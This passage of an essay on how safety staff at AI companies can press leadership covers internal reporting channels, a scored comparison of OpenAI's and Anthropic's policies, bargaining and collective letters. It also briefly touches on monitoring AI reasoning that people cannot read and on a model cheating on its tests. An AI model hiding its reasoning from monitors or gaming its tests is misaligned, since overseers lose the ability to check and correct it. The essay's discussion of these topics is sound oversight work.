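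The rule would also be hard to apply. A commenter on the forum post *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* (neuralese is a nickname for reasoning that people can't read) predicted a huge fight over whether a company's monitoring was good enough, with the decision always leaning towards release. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability*, published on 10 September 2026, suggests a less demanding step, in which companies would regularly report externally verified information about how far their designs allow hidden reasoning. This wouldn't stop anyone from building an opaque model, but one company could start reporting without waiting for the rest, and the reports would show whether there was a race that needed restraining.

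Successful attempts may never become public, so the public cases probably make persuasion look less effective than it is. Korbak, for instance, says he complained internally that METR, an outside evaluator, would not get enough access to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and put him on the team working with METR. His complaint may have helped, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have done the same without it.

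### Evidence that stays secret, and warnings that lose their force

Pachocki's claim about depth also shows how secrecy can stall an argument. OpenAI keeps its model designs secret, so an outside researcher can't check the figure, and an employee who knew it was wrong couldn't publish a correction. The evaluator has a similar problem if her strongest evidence is a set of instructions for making a weapon, which she shouldn't attach to a memo. She can describe her method and the result, and ask the decision-maker to have an expert he trusts review the instructions. If he refuses to let anyone review them, she at least learns that the quality of her evidence isn't the obstacle.

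An evaluator who objects to almost every launch can get a reputation for alarm, partly because her objections carry little information. Suppose one in ten launches is dangerous, and she objects to 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and 90 per cent of the safe ones. Her objection then raises the estimated chance that a launch is dangerous only from 10 per cent to about 10.5 per cent. If she objected to just 10 per cent of the safe ones, it would raise the estimate to about 51 per cent. She should therefore tell her managers when she thinks a launch is fine, and keep a list of her past predictions, including the wrong ones.

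An employee's general views about AI can also distract from a specific proposal. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi reproduces a public post in which Balesni put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10 per cent and backed the proposal as a way to lower it. The case for readable reasoning doesn't depend on that estimate, because readable reasoning would also help a company catch a model that cheats on its tests. There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI dismissed the proposal because of the estimate, but an executive who thought the estimate absurd might well have read the rest less carefully.

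### When to try something else

One refusal doesn't show that persuasion has failed, particularly if it comes with a reason. The evaluator should drop her objection if her manager shows her a sound test by an outside laboratory.

A staff member has better grounds to stop trying to persuade her manager if he can restate her argument accurately and still won't act, since explaining it again will add nothing. The same applies if he agrees but the agreed date passes without any change, or if he gives a new reason for not acting each time she answers the last one. If he says the decision isn't his but won't tell her whose it is, she can reasonably take her memo to the next level herself.

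Any of these should lower her estimate of the chance that an argument will work (*a* in the earlier inequality). That makes a sanction easier to justify, but it doesn't reduce the sanction's downsides.

A deadline may force her to act sooner. If the safeguards team needs an answer by 12 June, a refusal on 3 June leaves her nine days to try something else, but a friendly promise to think it over may leave her none.

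## Using the formal channels for raising concerns

If the evaluator's manager rejects her memo, she can take the dispute to a formal channel, a route for complaints with a named recipient and a set procedure. This puts her concern on record and may get it to someone who outranks her manager. It probably won't settle whether one week of testing is enough, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has set up its channel to decide such questions.

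### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, adopted in January (OpenAI, 2026), treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. Misconduct means breaking a law, a regulation or a company policy, or endangering people's health at work. Employees can report it to their manager, the HR, legal or compliance teams, or the Integrity Line, a hotline that has accepted anonymous reports since it opened in April 2024, according to a summary by OpenAI (2026). The company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and, barring exceptional circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. It checks for conflicts of interest before assigning the case. An investigator then gathers documents, interviews the people involved and settles the outcome with "the appropriate manager".

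An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that a model or product could harm customers, third parties or society. OpenAI prefers that staff raise these concerns in ordinary meetings, but they can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance and subject experts then check whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. They may conclude that the right people are deciding, or pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell the employee when the review is over, but it sets no deadline, doesn't promise to give reasons and mentions no appeal.

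It can be hard to tell which track a complaint belongs on. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but counts "intentional violations" of its AI policies as misconduct. A manager who skips a required test on purpose would therefore face a formal investigation, but one who skips it by mistake might not, and an employee rarely knows which happened. OpenAI promises in the Preparedness Framework to investigate reported violations, so that promise is worth citing in the employee's report.

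The shortened biology test would almost certainly go on the safety track, where the reviewers' question can work in the evaluator's favor. If the Safety Advisory Group received a summary saying that the test found nothing, with no mention that it ran for only one week, the group lacks information it needs and Compliance has a good reason to escalate. The evaluator would do better to write "the advisory group doesn't know the test was shortened" than "the test is too short". If the group does know, the review will probably end there.

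### Anthropic's reports of noncompliance

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lets staff report potential breaches of the policy anonymously or by name. Recipients include the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, and an executive who does not report to that officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct whatever it substantiates and document its findings. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. The policy sets no deadline for a reply, does not guarantee that the person who reported will see the findings, and provides no appeal.

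The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves launches and decides what the policy means when its wording is unclear. An employee who thinks a launch broke the policy may therefore be reporting it to the person who approved it. Anthropic addresses this by requiring that at least one recipient be a board member when a report concerns the officer's own conduct. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, notes that such reports previously went to Anthropic's president. A board member is a better choice, because a president works with the officer every day. An employee whose objection to a launch concerns the officer's conduct should say so in her report.

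The channel covers only the scaling policy. AIWI found in December 2025 that Anthropic handled other misconduct under policies it had not published. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), a revision posted in March added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Asking informally would help the evaluator, who may not know whether any rule covers the length of a test.

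### Google DeepMind's unpublished policy

Google DeepMind had published no whistleblowing policy by January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). Staff can report concerns internally, as Andreas Kirsch did about his contract before he resigned. But outsiders can't check who should have received his report, who should have investigated it or what reply he was owed. AIWI thinks companies with unpublished policies are unlikely to have stronger systems than OpenAI's. That is a reasonable guess, though a company can have a good procedure that its lawyers prefer not to publish.

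### Scoring the channels

A good channel should pass seven tests.

1. The people who receive and investigate a report are independent of the person it complains about.
2. Employees can report anonymously. This comes in degrees, and a question in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) distinguishes policies that merely allow anonymous reports from those that protect them technically, for example with an encrypted system.
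3. The company has to reply by a certain date. Otherwise it can wait until the launch has settled the matter.
4. The employee gets written reasons, so that she can see whether the reviewer understood her.
5. She can appeal to someone who did not make the first decision.
6. The company forbids retaliation.
7. It publishes how many reports it received and what came of them, which helps the next employee decide whether reporting is worth the trouble.

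The table scores the companies' promises in the policies described above, with one point for a pass and half a point for a partial pass. Google DeepMind has no column because it has published nothing to score.

| Test | OpenAI, misconduct | OpenAI, safety concerns | Anthropic, scaling policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | ½ (checks for conflicts of interest) | ½ (Compliance and experts review it) | 1 (choice of recipients, including a board member in some cases) |
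| Anonymity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deadline | 1 (2 business days, then 30 days) | 0 | 0 ("promptly") |
| Written reasons | ½ (some account of the outcome) | 0 (notice that the review is over) | ½ (written findings, but no promise to share them) |
| Appeal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ban on retaliation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Published statistics | 0 | 0 | 0 (quarterly updates to the board only) |
| Total out of 7 | 4 | 2½ | 3½ |

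Another reviewer could reasonably move any of these totals by half a point, but the gap between OpenAI's two tracks is harder to dispute. OpenAI assigns an investigator and a response date to reports of expenses fraud, but not to reports of a dangerous model. Risk is harder to judge than fraud, but a company can promise an answer within ten days without being certain about the risk.

The full marks for anonymity, which California law now requires large developers to offer, are also generous. OpenAI says it cannot see the metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter. But if only five people know that the biology test was cut, and one of them has already sent her manager a memo about it, she can be identified without metadata. An evaluator who argues openly first, which is usually more persuasive, therefore loses most of her anonymity if she later uses the hotline. OpenAI's hotline also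 sends reports to Compliance, whereas the AI employees who signed the June 2024 open letter wanted an anonymous route to the board and to regulators, as Sherry reported.

The ban on retaliation may also deserve less than a full point. AIWI observes that a company policy usually creates no legal rights of its own, and that American technology companies can generally dismiss staff at will. OpenAI's definition of retaliation covers subtle forms such as isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". An employee who gets a poor review after reporting a concern would have to show that the review was a punishment.

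### What the published gradings measure

AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on its earlier, three-page policy. It judged that the thirteen-page replacement addressed eight of them at least partly, including three of the five it considered critical. The remaining gaps it listed included the lack of an appeal process, the lack of published figures and doubts about Compliance's independence from executives. AIWI campaigns for companies to publish these policies and discussed its findings with OpenAI, so it had reasons both to find fault and to be polite. It called the policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company's, but such a policy could still score low on the safety track.

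The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) compares how much each company reveals about its whistleblowing policy. OpenAI had a public policy at the time. Anthropic named its three main reporting channels on its website and gave the institute further details in a survey. Because the comparison measures only openness, a company could get full marks for publishing a bad policy.

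*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. Speaking up falls under "risk culture", one part of a governance section on which the median company scored 20 per cent. A company that copied the best governance practice already in use in the industry would have scored 75. This gap is larger than in any other part of the study, perhaps because AI companies can copy governance structures such as audit committees from banks, but have no existing method to copy for measuring the risk of a new model.

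Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75 per cent for having a senior risk officer, against a median of zero. That officer both receives complaints and approves launches, so a high governance score doesn't guarantee an independent channel. The researchers assessed whether a company had made a commitment, not whether it kept it. Their scores for Anthropic predate its rewritten policy.

### A process for disputes of judgement

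*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) distinguishes reporting mechanisms, which make sure leaders hear a dissenting view, from resolution mechanisms, which try to settle the disagreement. The companies' channels for safety concerns are closer to reporting mechanisms. The paper recommends the Differing Professional Opinions process of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, as a model for resolution mechanisms. An NRC employee can use it to disagree with the agency on a technical matter, even if nobody has broken a rule.

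The employee writes up her disagreement, and a panel of three reviews it. Ideally, the panelists have the right expertise and are outside her chain of command. She can suggest names for one of the seats. If she wants to stay anonymous, a surrogate can represent her. The panel reports to a senior manager, who makes the decision, and she can appeal if she thinks the decision doesn't address her concern.

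At an AI developer, the evaluator might file a two-page statement saying that one week of testing can't support a finding of no danger. The panel might consist of a biologist from another team, a statistician and a security researcher she proposed. They would ask her managers why they shortened the test, and would learn at this stage whether an outside laboratory had already run a similar one. They would also check her numbers, and could replace her guess that the short test catches half of all dangerous models with a count of how many past results had turned up in the first week.

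Suppose the panel concludes that a clean one-week result leaves an 8 per cent chance that the model could give a novice real help. That settles the technical part of the dispute. Leadership still decides whether 8 per cent is acceptable, but an executive must now accept that figure in writing or explain why the panel is wrong. He could also take the compromise in her memo and launch with the stricter safeguards until the remaining tests are done. If he accepts the risk as it stands, she can appeal to the board's safety committee.

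One drawback of the process for an AI developer is that it is slow. In 2013 Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed a differing opinion about whether the plant met its earthquake requirements. The NRC rejected it, and turned down his appeal in September 2014, more than a year after he filed. A reactor runs for decades, so a decision after a year can still matter, but an AI developer may have released two more models by then. The developer would need a panel that could report within a week or two, and a rule about what happens to the launch in the meantime.

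Peck may have been wrong about the earthquakes, so his defeat doesn't show that the process failed. He did get an expert review and a reasoned answer, which is more than OpenAI promises through its safety track. More generally, Hastings-Woodhouse writes that fear of retaliation has often deterred government employees from using dissent channels, and that retaliation has occasionally happened despite formal bans. She also reports that the US Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblowers' complaints, has called legal protection for people who use such channels "untested."

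An AI company's panel would have a further weakness, because its members would probably own shares in the company whose launch they were reviewing. An outside member would help, if the company trusted that person with the test results. The company could easily afford the panel, since paying three experts for two weeks would cost very little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars spent training the model.

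### Why employees don't use the channels

People often keep quiet at work, even about issues they think are important. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees in several industries, and 85 per cent recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. The most common reason they gave was fear that others would think badly of them. The sample is small, and the 85 per cent includes anyone who recalled even one such occasion, so the figure doesn't measure what share of problems go unreported.

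In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), Detert and Edmondson used four studies to identify unspoken beliefs behind this silence, such as "don't go over your boss's head", "don't embarrass the boss in public" and "don't speak up without solid data or a solution". People who held these beliefs more strongly were more likely to stay silent. The rule about data is particularly harmful in safety work. The evaluator is complaining that the company cut short the test that would have produced the data, so if she waits for that data, she will never report.

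The fear of consequences isn't irrational either. AIWI cites figures that 75 per cent of the insiders in successful SEC cases in 2021 had first reported internally, and that 95 per cent of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had done so. The two figures describe different groups, but if they described the same one, people who reported internally would have faced about six times the risk of retaliation that the others did. The true ratio could be quite different. One simple reason for a gap is that employers can't punish people for reports they don't know about.

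The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially when company lawyers handle the reports, because those lawyers must act for the company. This advice is sound for someone reporting fraud to an agency that can prosecute it, but it fits the evaluator less well, since she may have no law to invoke and only her company can restore the test. AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer before escalating anything serious suits her better. The Dodd-Frank Act, a federal law, does not protect people from retaliation if they report only internally and not to the SEC.

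AIWI says it has evidence that many AI staff don't know, understand or trust their companies' policies for raising concerns. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October 2026 probably weakened that trust. The researchers warned that their dismissal was having a chilling effect on former colleagues, KJZZ reported. OpenAI's research leaders replied, in a statement printed by Financial Express, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns". Even if that is true, an employee who can't see the evidence may decide not to risk raising a concern. The company could ease this fear by publishing how many people had used the Integrity Line to raise safety concerns and how many of them still worked there a year later.

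### Channels that absorb complaints

A more cynical objection is that a channel can work smoothly and change nothing. The employee spends three weeks on her report, the reviewers thank her, the launch goes ahead, and executives can say that they considered every concern. OpenAI's safety track allows this, because Compliance can close a case once it finds that the right people made the decision. In the policy, OpenAI also invites staff who dislike a decision to consider whether leaders made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate, and if so to accept that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This advice is reasonable but incomplete, because well-meaning people can debate a launch thoroughly and still release something dangerous.

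Even when a company agrees with an employee that it has broken a rule, it can respond by relaxing the rule. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its scaling policy in 2024, it found that it had finished one set of tests three days late. It responded by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed work. The evaluator might well agree with that reason.

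Published statistics would help distinguish a channel that acts on valid concerns from one that only collects complaints. If one safety concern in five deserved a change of decision, a fair channel that handled 20 concerns would have only about a 1 per cent chance of changing nothing. A company that reported 20 concerns and no changes would need to explain the result, though it might answer that fewer than one in five of its staff's concerns deserved a change. The figures would need to separate changes to a launch from changes to the wording of a document. Anthropic's board already receives quarterly updates on reports, so the company could publish a redacted version of those updates without much extra work.

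The evaluator can't wait for statistics, because her safeguards team needs an answer by 12 June. Even the 30-day update on OpenAI's misconduct track would come too late if her manager refused on 3 June. She should file the same day, put the deadline in the first line and ask who will decide if the reviewers haven't finished by then. She should also state the most important fact, that the test ran for one week instead of four, in a form that Compliance can forward to the advisory group without rewriting. If nobody replies, the report will at least make it harder for leadership to claim later that it didn't know.

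## Offering leadership something in return

While she waits for an answer to her report, the evaluator can offer her manager a trade. Gamson expected neutral groups to offer trades, and the approach suits her if she thinks her manager will keep a bargain that benefits him. Even if she distrusts him, they could trade if each side delivered in stages and she could check what he had done.

### What safety staff can trade

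People with scarce enough skills can bargain with their willingness to join or stay, because a company will give up a lot to get them. Ilya Sutskever confirmed in court that he turned down a $6 million salary at Google to help found OpenAI, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). Elon Musk, another co-founder, has called Sutskever's recruitment "the linchpin" of the company's success.

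Most evaluators can gain more by offering work that removes an obstacle to launch. They might shorten a slow test or answer a regulator's question that nobody else on the staff understands.

A respected researcher can also lend the company her credibility. If she tells regulators or potential recruits that it tests its models well, they may believe her when they wouldn't believe the press office. She can offer to describe a good decision in public once leadership has made it. Her praise helps only while people think she would have kept quiet if it were undeserved. But she can't trade her findings, because an evaluator who reports a clean result in return for a longer test next time makes all her results worthless, including the ones she wants leadership to act on.

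### A bargain over the biology test

She should start by finding out what her manager would lose if the launch were delayed. If a rival is about to release a similar model, every day of delay may matter to him. If he is worried about paying for the test, or about engineers standing idle, she can help with that without changing the date.

Suppose the evaluator's manager wants shorter tests because every launch now waits four weeks for the biology tests. She could design a two-week version in which one group tries to get round the model's refusals while another runs the trials with novices, both starting on a nearly finished copy of the model. In return, she could ask for a two-week minimum for this launch and every future one. Her manager would give up a week on this launch, but later tests would take two weeks instead of four.

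She has to make sure the faster, two-week test is good enough to offer. On the assumptions in her memo, a clean result after four weeks left about a 2 per cent chance that the model was dangerous, compared with 11 per cent after one week. If the two-week test caught 80 per cent of dangerous models, a clean result would leave about a 5 per cent chance. She could try it on the previous model, which gave its most worrying result in week three of testing. If the two-week test misses that result, she shouldn't offer it.

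Next she needs to ask for something observable, such as "ten working days of testing on the version we will release, with at least 20 novices". Without a minimum number of novices, her manager could keep the test open for ten days and assign one person to it. If she asked him only to "take biology testing seriously", they could disagree about whether he had.

The bargain also needs dates and someone to check that both sides keep it. She might send him the outline by 5 June, he would write the minimum into the test protocol by 8 June, and she would build the rest after that, so neither has to deliver everything before the other acts. A colleague who keeps the launch checklist could confirm the number of days and novices from the test logs. If the manager can't change the protocol himself, she needs the signature of someone who can.

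Finally, they should agree on what happens if either side breaks the agreement. If the company stops the test early, it could launch with the stricter biology safeguards and tell the Safety Advisory Group how many days the test ran. This is better than her refusing to help with the next launch, because it reduces the danger from this one. If she doesn't deliver the design, he doesn't have to keep his side of the agreement.

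### The leverage of people with job offers

*Potential employees have a unique lever*, an anonymous forum post by someone who works at an AI company, argues for bargaining before joining. An offer shows that the company wants the candidate, and her recruiter will have to explain to a manager if she turns it down. The author suggests that she thank the recruiter, say she is excited about the job, and name a few changes that would make the decision easy. She should tell the recruiter if safety is her reason for declining, and if she accepts, she can publicly praise whatever the company does well.

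The author has never heard of a company withdrawing an offer over requests like these, but warns against making them before the offer, during interviews. Companies can attend to only a few demands, so candidates do better if many ask for the same things.

The evidence is thin, and the post calls it "anecdata". The author has seen people with offers win concessions and has heard recruiters say that such requests influence strategy, but the post doesn't identify a company, a concession or how many people asked and got nothing. Candidates who succeed are more likely to talk about it, and some companies may have "conceded" what they had already planned. The post's named example is Google, which changed its sexual harassment rules and let a Pentagon contract lapse after employees objected in large numbers. Those people were existing staff applying pressure rather than candidates with offers. The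 concession on military work didn't last, since DeepMind staff were resigning over military contracts in 2026.

A company also risks little by making promises to a candidate. Her leverage mostly ends when she signs, while a larger safety team or a more independent board would come months later, if at all. And a recruiter can't bind the board. The candidate can protect herself somewhat by asking for things the company can do before she signs or put in her contract.

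| What she wants | What she could check | Who could grant it |
|---|---|---|
| A larger alignment team | Ten new posts advertised before she signs | The head of research |
| A credible safety plan | The plan itself, published before she signs | The chief executive |
| Independent audits | The auditor's name and a date for a public report | The chief executive |
| An empowered, independent board | Published rules for appointing and removing directors | The board |
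| Time for her own safety research | A fixed share of her hours, written into her contract | Her future manager |

An ordinary candidate asking alone could easily get only the last of these. Getting the others would take someone as sought after as Sutskever, or many people asking at once.

Companies may respond by hiring people who ask for less. The author acknowledges this risk but argues that the best researchers currently tend to be the ones who worry about safety, though that may change. A candidate must also be prepared to turn down the job, which is hard when the equity may be worth more than a million dollars. If she turns it down, the company may hire someone less worried about safety.

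### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, which was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said at the top of *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was dedicating 20 per cent of the computing power ("compute") it had secured so far to "this effort". Further down, it promised the same share "over the next four years" to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment, and said it expected many teams to contribute.

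The announcement also invited outstanding researchers to apply for jobs. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). OpenAI therefore got recruits and praise from the bargain almost at once, and gave itself four years to deliver the compute.

The team received far less computing power than it expected. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never came close to receiving that share. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" capacity in between, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. The team still published an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage held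 back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders resigned.

Four employees later told the New Yorker that the real share was 1 to 2 per cent, according to Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*. Some of the four may also have been Kahn's sources, so the two reports may not be fully independent.

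It is harder to say exactly what OpenAI broke, because one of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. The New Yorker's figure would fit the last reading. The team knew it was short of compute, but on that reading it couldn't have proved a breach until 2027.

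The phrase "secured to date" made the promise smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and doubled the total every year, 20 units would be 20 per cent of the total in the first year but 2.5 per cent in the fourth. If the company spread those 20 units over the four years, at five a year, the share would fall from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent.

In the summer of 2024, senators asked OpenAI in a letter (US Senate, 2024) whether it planned to honour the commitment. Altman answered publicly that the company was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources "to safety efforts across the entire company", NDTV reported. He had some basis for this, because the announcement mentioned other teams, but it also described OpenAI's work on the safety of current models as additional to the new team's research. If that work counts too, OpenAI can meet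 part of the commitment with compute it would have used anyway. Altman's answer also doesn't explain why executives kept refusing requests from the team that the company had called its "chief basic research bet".

Five sources told Kahn that the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then lost his board seat. Without him, the team had nobody with enough influence to win arguments over compute, but another source said the problem had been there from the start. In either case, the team had to win its allocation again each quarter, so the original promise gave it little protection.

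OpenAI could have promised the team a fixed number of chips from a set date, with a schedule of increases. It could also have sent the usage logs to the board every month and agreed in advance to approve the team's requests for extra capacity whenever the allocation fell short. The logs would have shown a shortfall within weeks, while Sutskever was still at the company and could object.

An employee should also check an assurance with the people it concerns. In *Under Threat of Perjury*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified under oath that Altman once told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. She testified that this wasn't true. Murati now runs another AI company, and this is her account of a private exchange. Still, an employee who is told that the lawyers have approved something can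 confirm it with them. Checking doesn't require suspecting a lie, since executives also misremember, change jobs and lose budgets.

### What a company gives its critics

Companies make offers to critics too. An executive might respond to the evaluator's complaint with a pay rise, a better title, a research budget or a seat on a committee. Offering a seat is an example of what the sociologist Philip Selznick called co-optation, in which an organization brings outsiders into its decision-making to reduce the threat they pose. His 1949 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American government agency, found that the farming interests the agency brought in also changed its policies. A critic who accepts a seat may therefore gain real influence.

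She can tell a fair settlement from a payment for silence by asking whether the offer fixes the problem. Spending $300,000 a year on a permanent panel of novices for biology tests would address her complaint, but adding the same amount to her pay would leave the next test just as short. She may deserve the rise and can accept it, but not on condition that she drops the subject. Even without that condition, she may object less often after accepting it.

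It also matters whether the company can take the benefit away. If an executive renews a safety researcher's budget every quarter, she has a reason to stay on good terms with him, whereas a two-year budget leaves her freer to disagree. She should tell her colleagues what she has accepted, so that they can decide how much less weight to give her opinion when she next defends the company.

Money doesn't always keep people quiet. Sutskever held about $7 billion of OpenAI shares, Observer reported, when he testified in May 2026 that he had collected evidence of what he saw as Altman's dishonesty. But he had already left the company, and he had less choice about what to say under oath.

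Access is more complicated, because a critic often needs it to learn anything. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman said OpenAI would follow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

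thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but concludes that they don't meet Altman's pledge. The engagements are short, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI says it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and describes this as a first phase.

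The limits on publication vary. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo's terms are closer to a fair settlement because readers can learn that something is missing. With Transluce, readers may not be able to tell whether it found no problems or couldn't publish the ones it found. All four also have a reason to be tactful if they hope for a second phase.

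### Offers that are really threats

Suppose the evaluator tells her manager that she will stay until the launch if he restores the test. This is an offer of extra weeks of work if she was already leaving for another job, but a threat to resign if she had meant to stay, however politely she puts it. The philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing the consequences with the normal and expected course of events. By that standard, she is making a threat if refusing would leave the manager worse off than if she had never spoken.

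By this test, a job candidate who makes requests before accepting is making an offer, because the company has no claim on her work yet. If she adds that she will post her reasons online unless the company agrees, she is also making a threat. An employee who volunteers to do another team's overdue paperwork is making an offer too, but if she holds back her own paperwork until she gets her way, she is imposing a sanction.

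If an evaluator helps with three launches in a row, her manager will start to plan on it, and he may see a condition on the fourth as a punishment rather than an offer. She can avoid this by saying each time that the help is for that launch only.

If she does mean to resign over the test, she should say so plainly. A manager who thinks she is making an offer may turn it down because he expects a refusal to have no consequences.

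## Acting with colleagues: open letters and threats to leave

If the evaluator tells her manager that she will resign over the biology test, the company may decide it can manage without her, but losing 19 of her colleagues as well would be much harder. A group can do the company more harm than one person can, and the company can't easily punish everyone in it. But the members first have to persuade one another to join, and two of the three best-known letters by AI staff made no threats.

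### When a company gives in

A collective sanction works if the likely cost of the threatened action exceeds the cost of conceding. Let *q* be the chance, as leadership sees it, that staff will do what they threaten, *L* the company's loss if they do, and *K* the cost of giving in. Leadership does better to concede when

*qL* > *K*.

Suppose 20 evaluators say they will resign unless the company restores the three missing weeks of testing. Losing them all would cost $100 million in delayed launches, recruitment and bad publicity, while a three-week delay would cost $30 million. Leadership should give in if it thinks the chance of them leaving is above 30 per cent. If the evaluators ask only for the fallback in the evaluator's memo, an on-time launch with stricter safeguards, conceding might cost $5 million.

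| Chance that they leave | Expected cost of refusing | Response to the $30m demand | Response to the $5m demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $4m | Refuse | Refuse |
| 20% | $20m | Refuse | Concede |
| 50% | $50m | Concede | Concede |
| 90% | $90m | Concede | Concede |

Asking for less can therefore achieve as much as making the threat more believable. The number of people threatening to leave also matters. If only five evaluators did so and the loss shrank in proportion, it would be $25 million, too little to justify a $30 million delay even if they were certain to leave. Leadership may also worry that giving in will invite more threats. If it puts the cost of that risk at $20 million, the 20 evaluators have to convince it that they are at least 50 per cent likely to leave.

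Staff who sign a letter threatening to resign if a model launches without a planned safety test may struggle to make the threat credible. Once the model has launched, resigning won't restore the test, and an evaluator with $2.5 million of unvested equity would lose it for nothing. Executives can work this out too, so they will take the threat more seriously if the signatories have other job offers or little left to vest.

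How much a company loses when staff leave depends on who they are. The investor writing for Brookings calls losing staff "potentially fatal" for AI developers, and quotes a technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, though the number has since grown. Evaluators may be easier to replace than these model builders. The Astral Codex Ten post *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* also warns that AI could start making researchers obsolete as soon as next year, so staff may never have this much leverage again.

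### Why people who agree don't sign

Restoring the test would benefit everyone who worries about the launch, including those who did nothing to help. A colleague might estimate that his signature would raise the chance of success by only half a percentage point, while he could lose his job and his unvested shares for signing. He may hope the letter succeeds but leave the signing to others, which is called free riding.

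The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups overcome free riding only with selective incentives, meaning rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. Fireman and Gamson (1977), in *Utilitarian Logic in the Resource Mobilization Perspective*, accept that people with a common interest don't automatically pursue it, but doubt that selective incentives are the usual remedy. They point out that organizers built the first big unions despite having much less to offer workers than the employers who fought them, who could hire, promote and fire workers according to their attitude to the union.

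An AI developer has an even larger advantage over organizers, who can't match a $4 million equity grant. Fireman and Gamson think organizers more often succeed by building solidarity, making people aware of shared interests, and creating opportunities to act. They acknowledge that Olson was explaining long-established unions and lobbies rather than short campaigns. Their account suggests that the evaluator should start with colleagues who already trust one another and spend her time explaining what a one-week test would miss.

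### Thresholds and conditional signatures

Employees who agree can also fail to act because each fears being among the first. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described people by their thresholds, the number of others who must act before they will. Suppose that in a group of 100 employees, one would sign a letter even if nobody else had, another would sign after one other person, another after two, and so on up to 99. The first signature brings in the second, and soon all 100 have signed. If the employee with a threshold of one is missing, the first person still signs, but everyone else is waiting for at least two signatures, so nobody else signs.

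The two groups have almost identical opinions, so a letter with only one signature is poor evidence that the rest of the staff are content. Likewise, if nearly everybody signs a letter, many of the signers may be people who would never have started it.

Conditional signatures can help. Each employee tells a trusted outsider, such as a lawyer, how many others must sign before her own name may appear. The outsider holds the signatures in escrow, keeping them secret until the conditions are met. Suppose the missing employee returns but now wants 50 others to sign. If people sign openly one after another, the letter still stops at one name. With escrow, the lawyer can see that if all 100 sign, each has 99 others, which is enough for even the most cautious, so she releases every name at once.

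Escrow can't make people willing to sign if they aren't already. With the missing employee still absent, there would have been only 99 people, and any group of two or more would have included someone who was one signature short of the number they required. But escrow does weaken the temptation to free-ride, because someone who knows that the letter has 59 of the 60 names it needs can't tell themselves that their own makes no difference.

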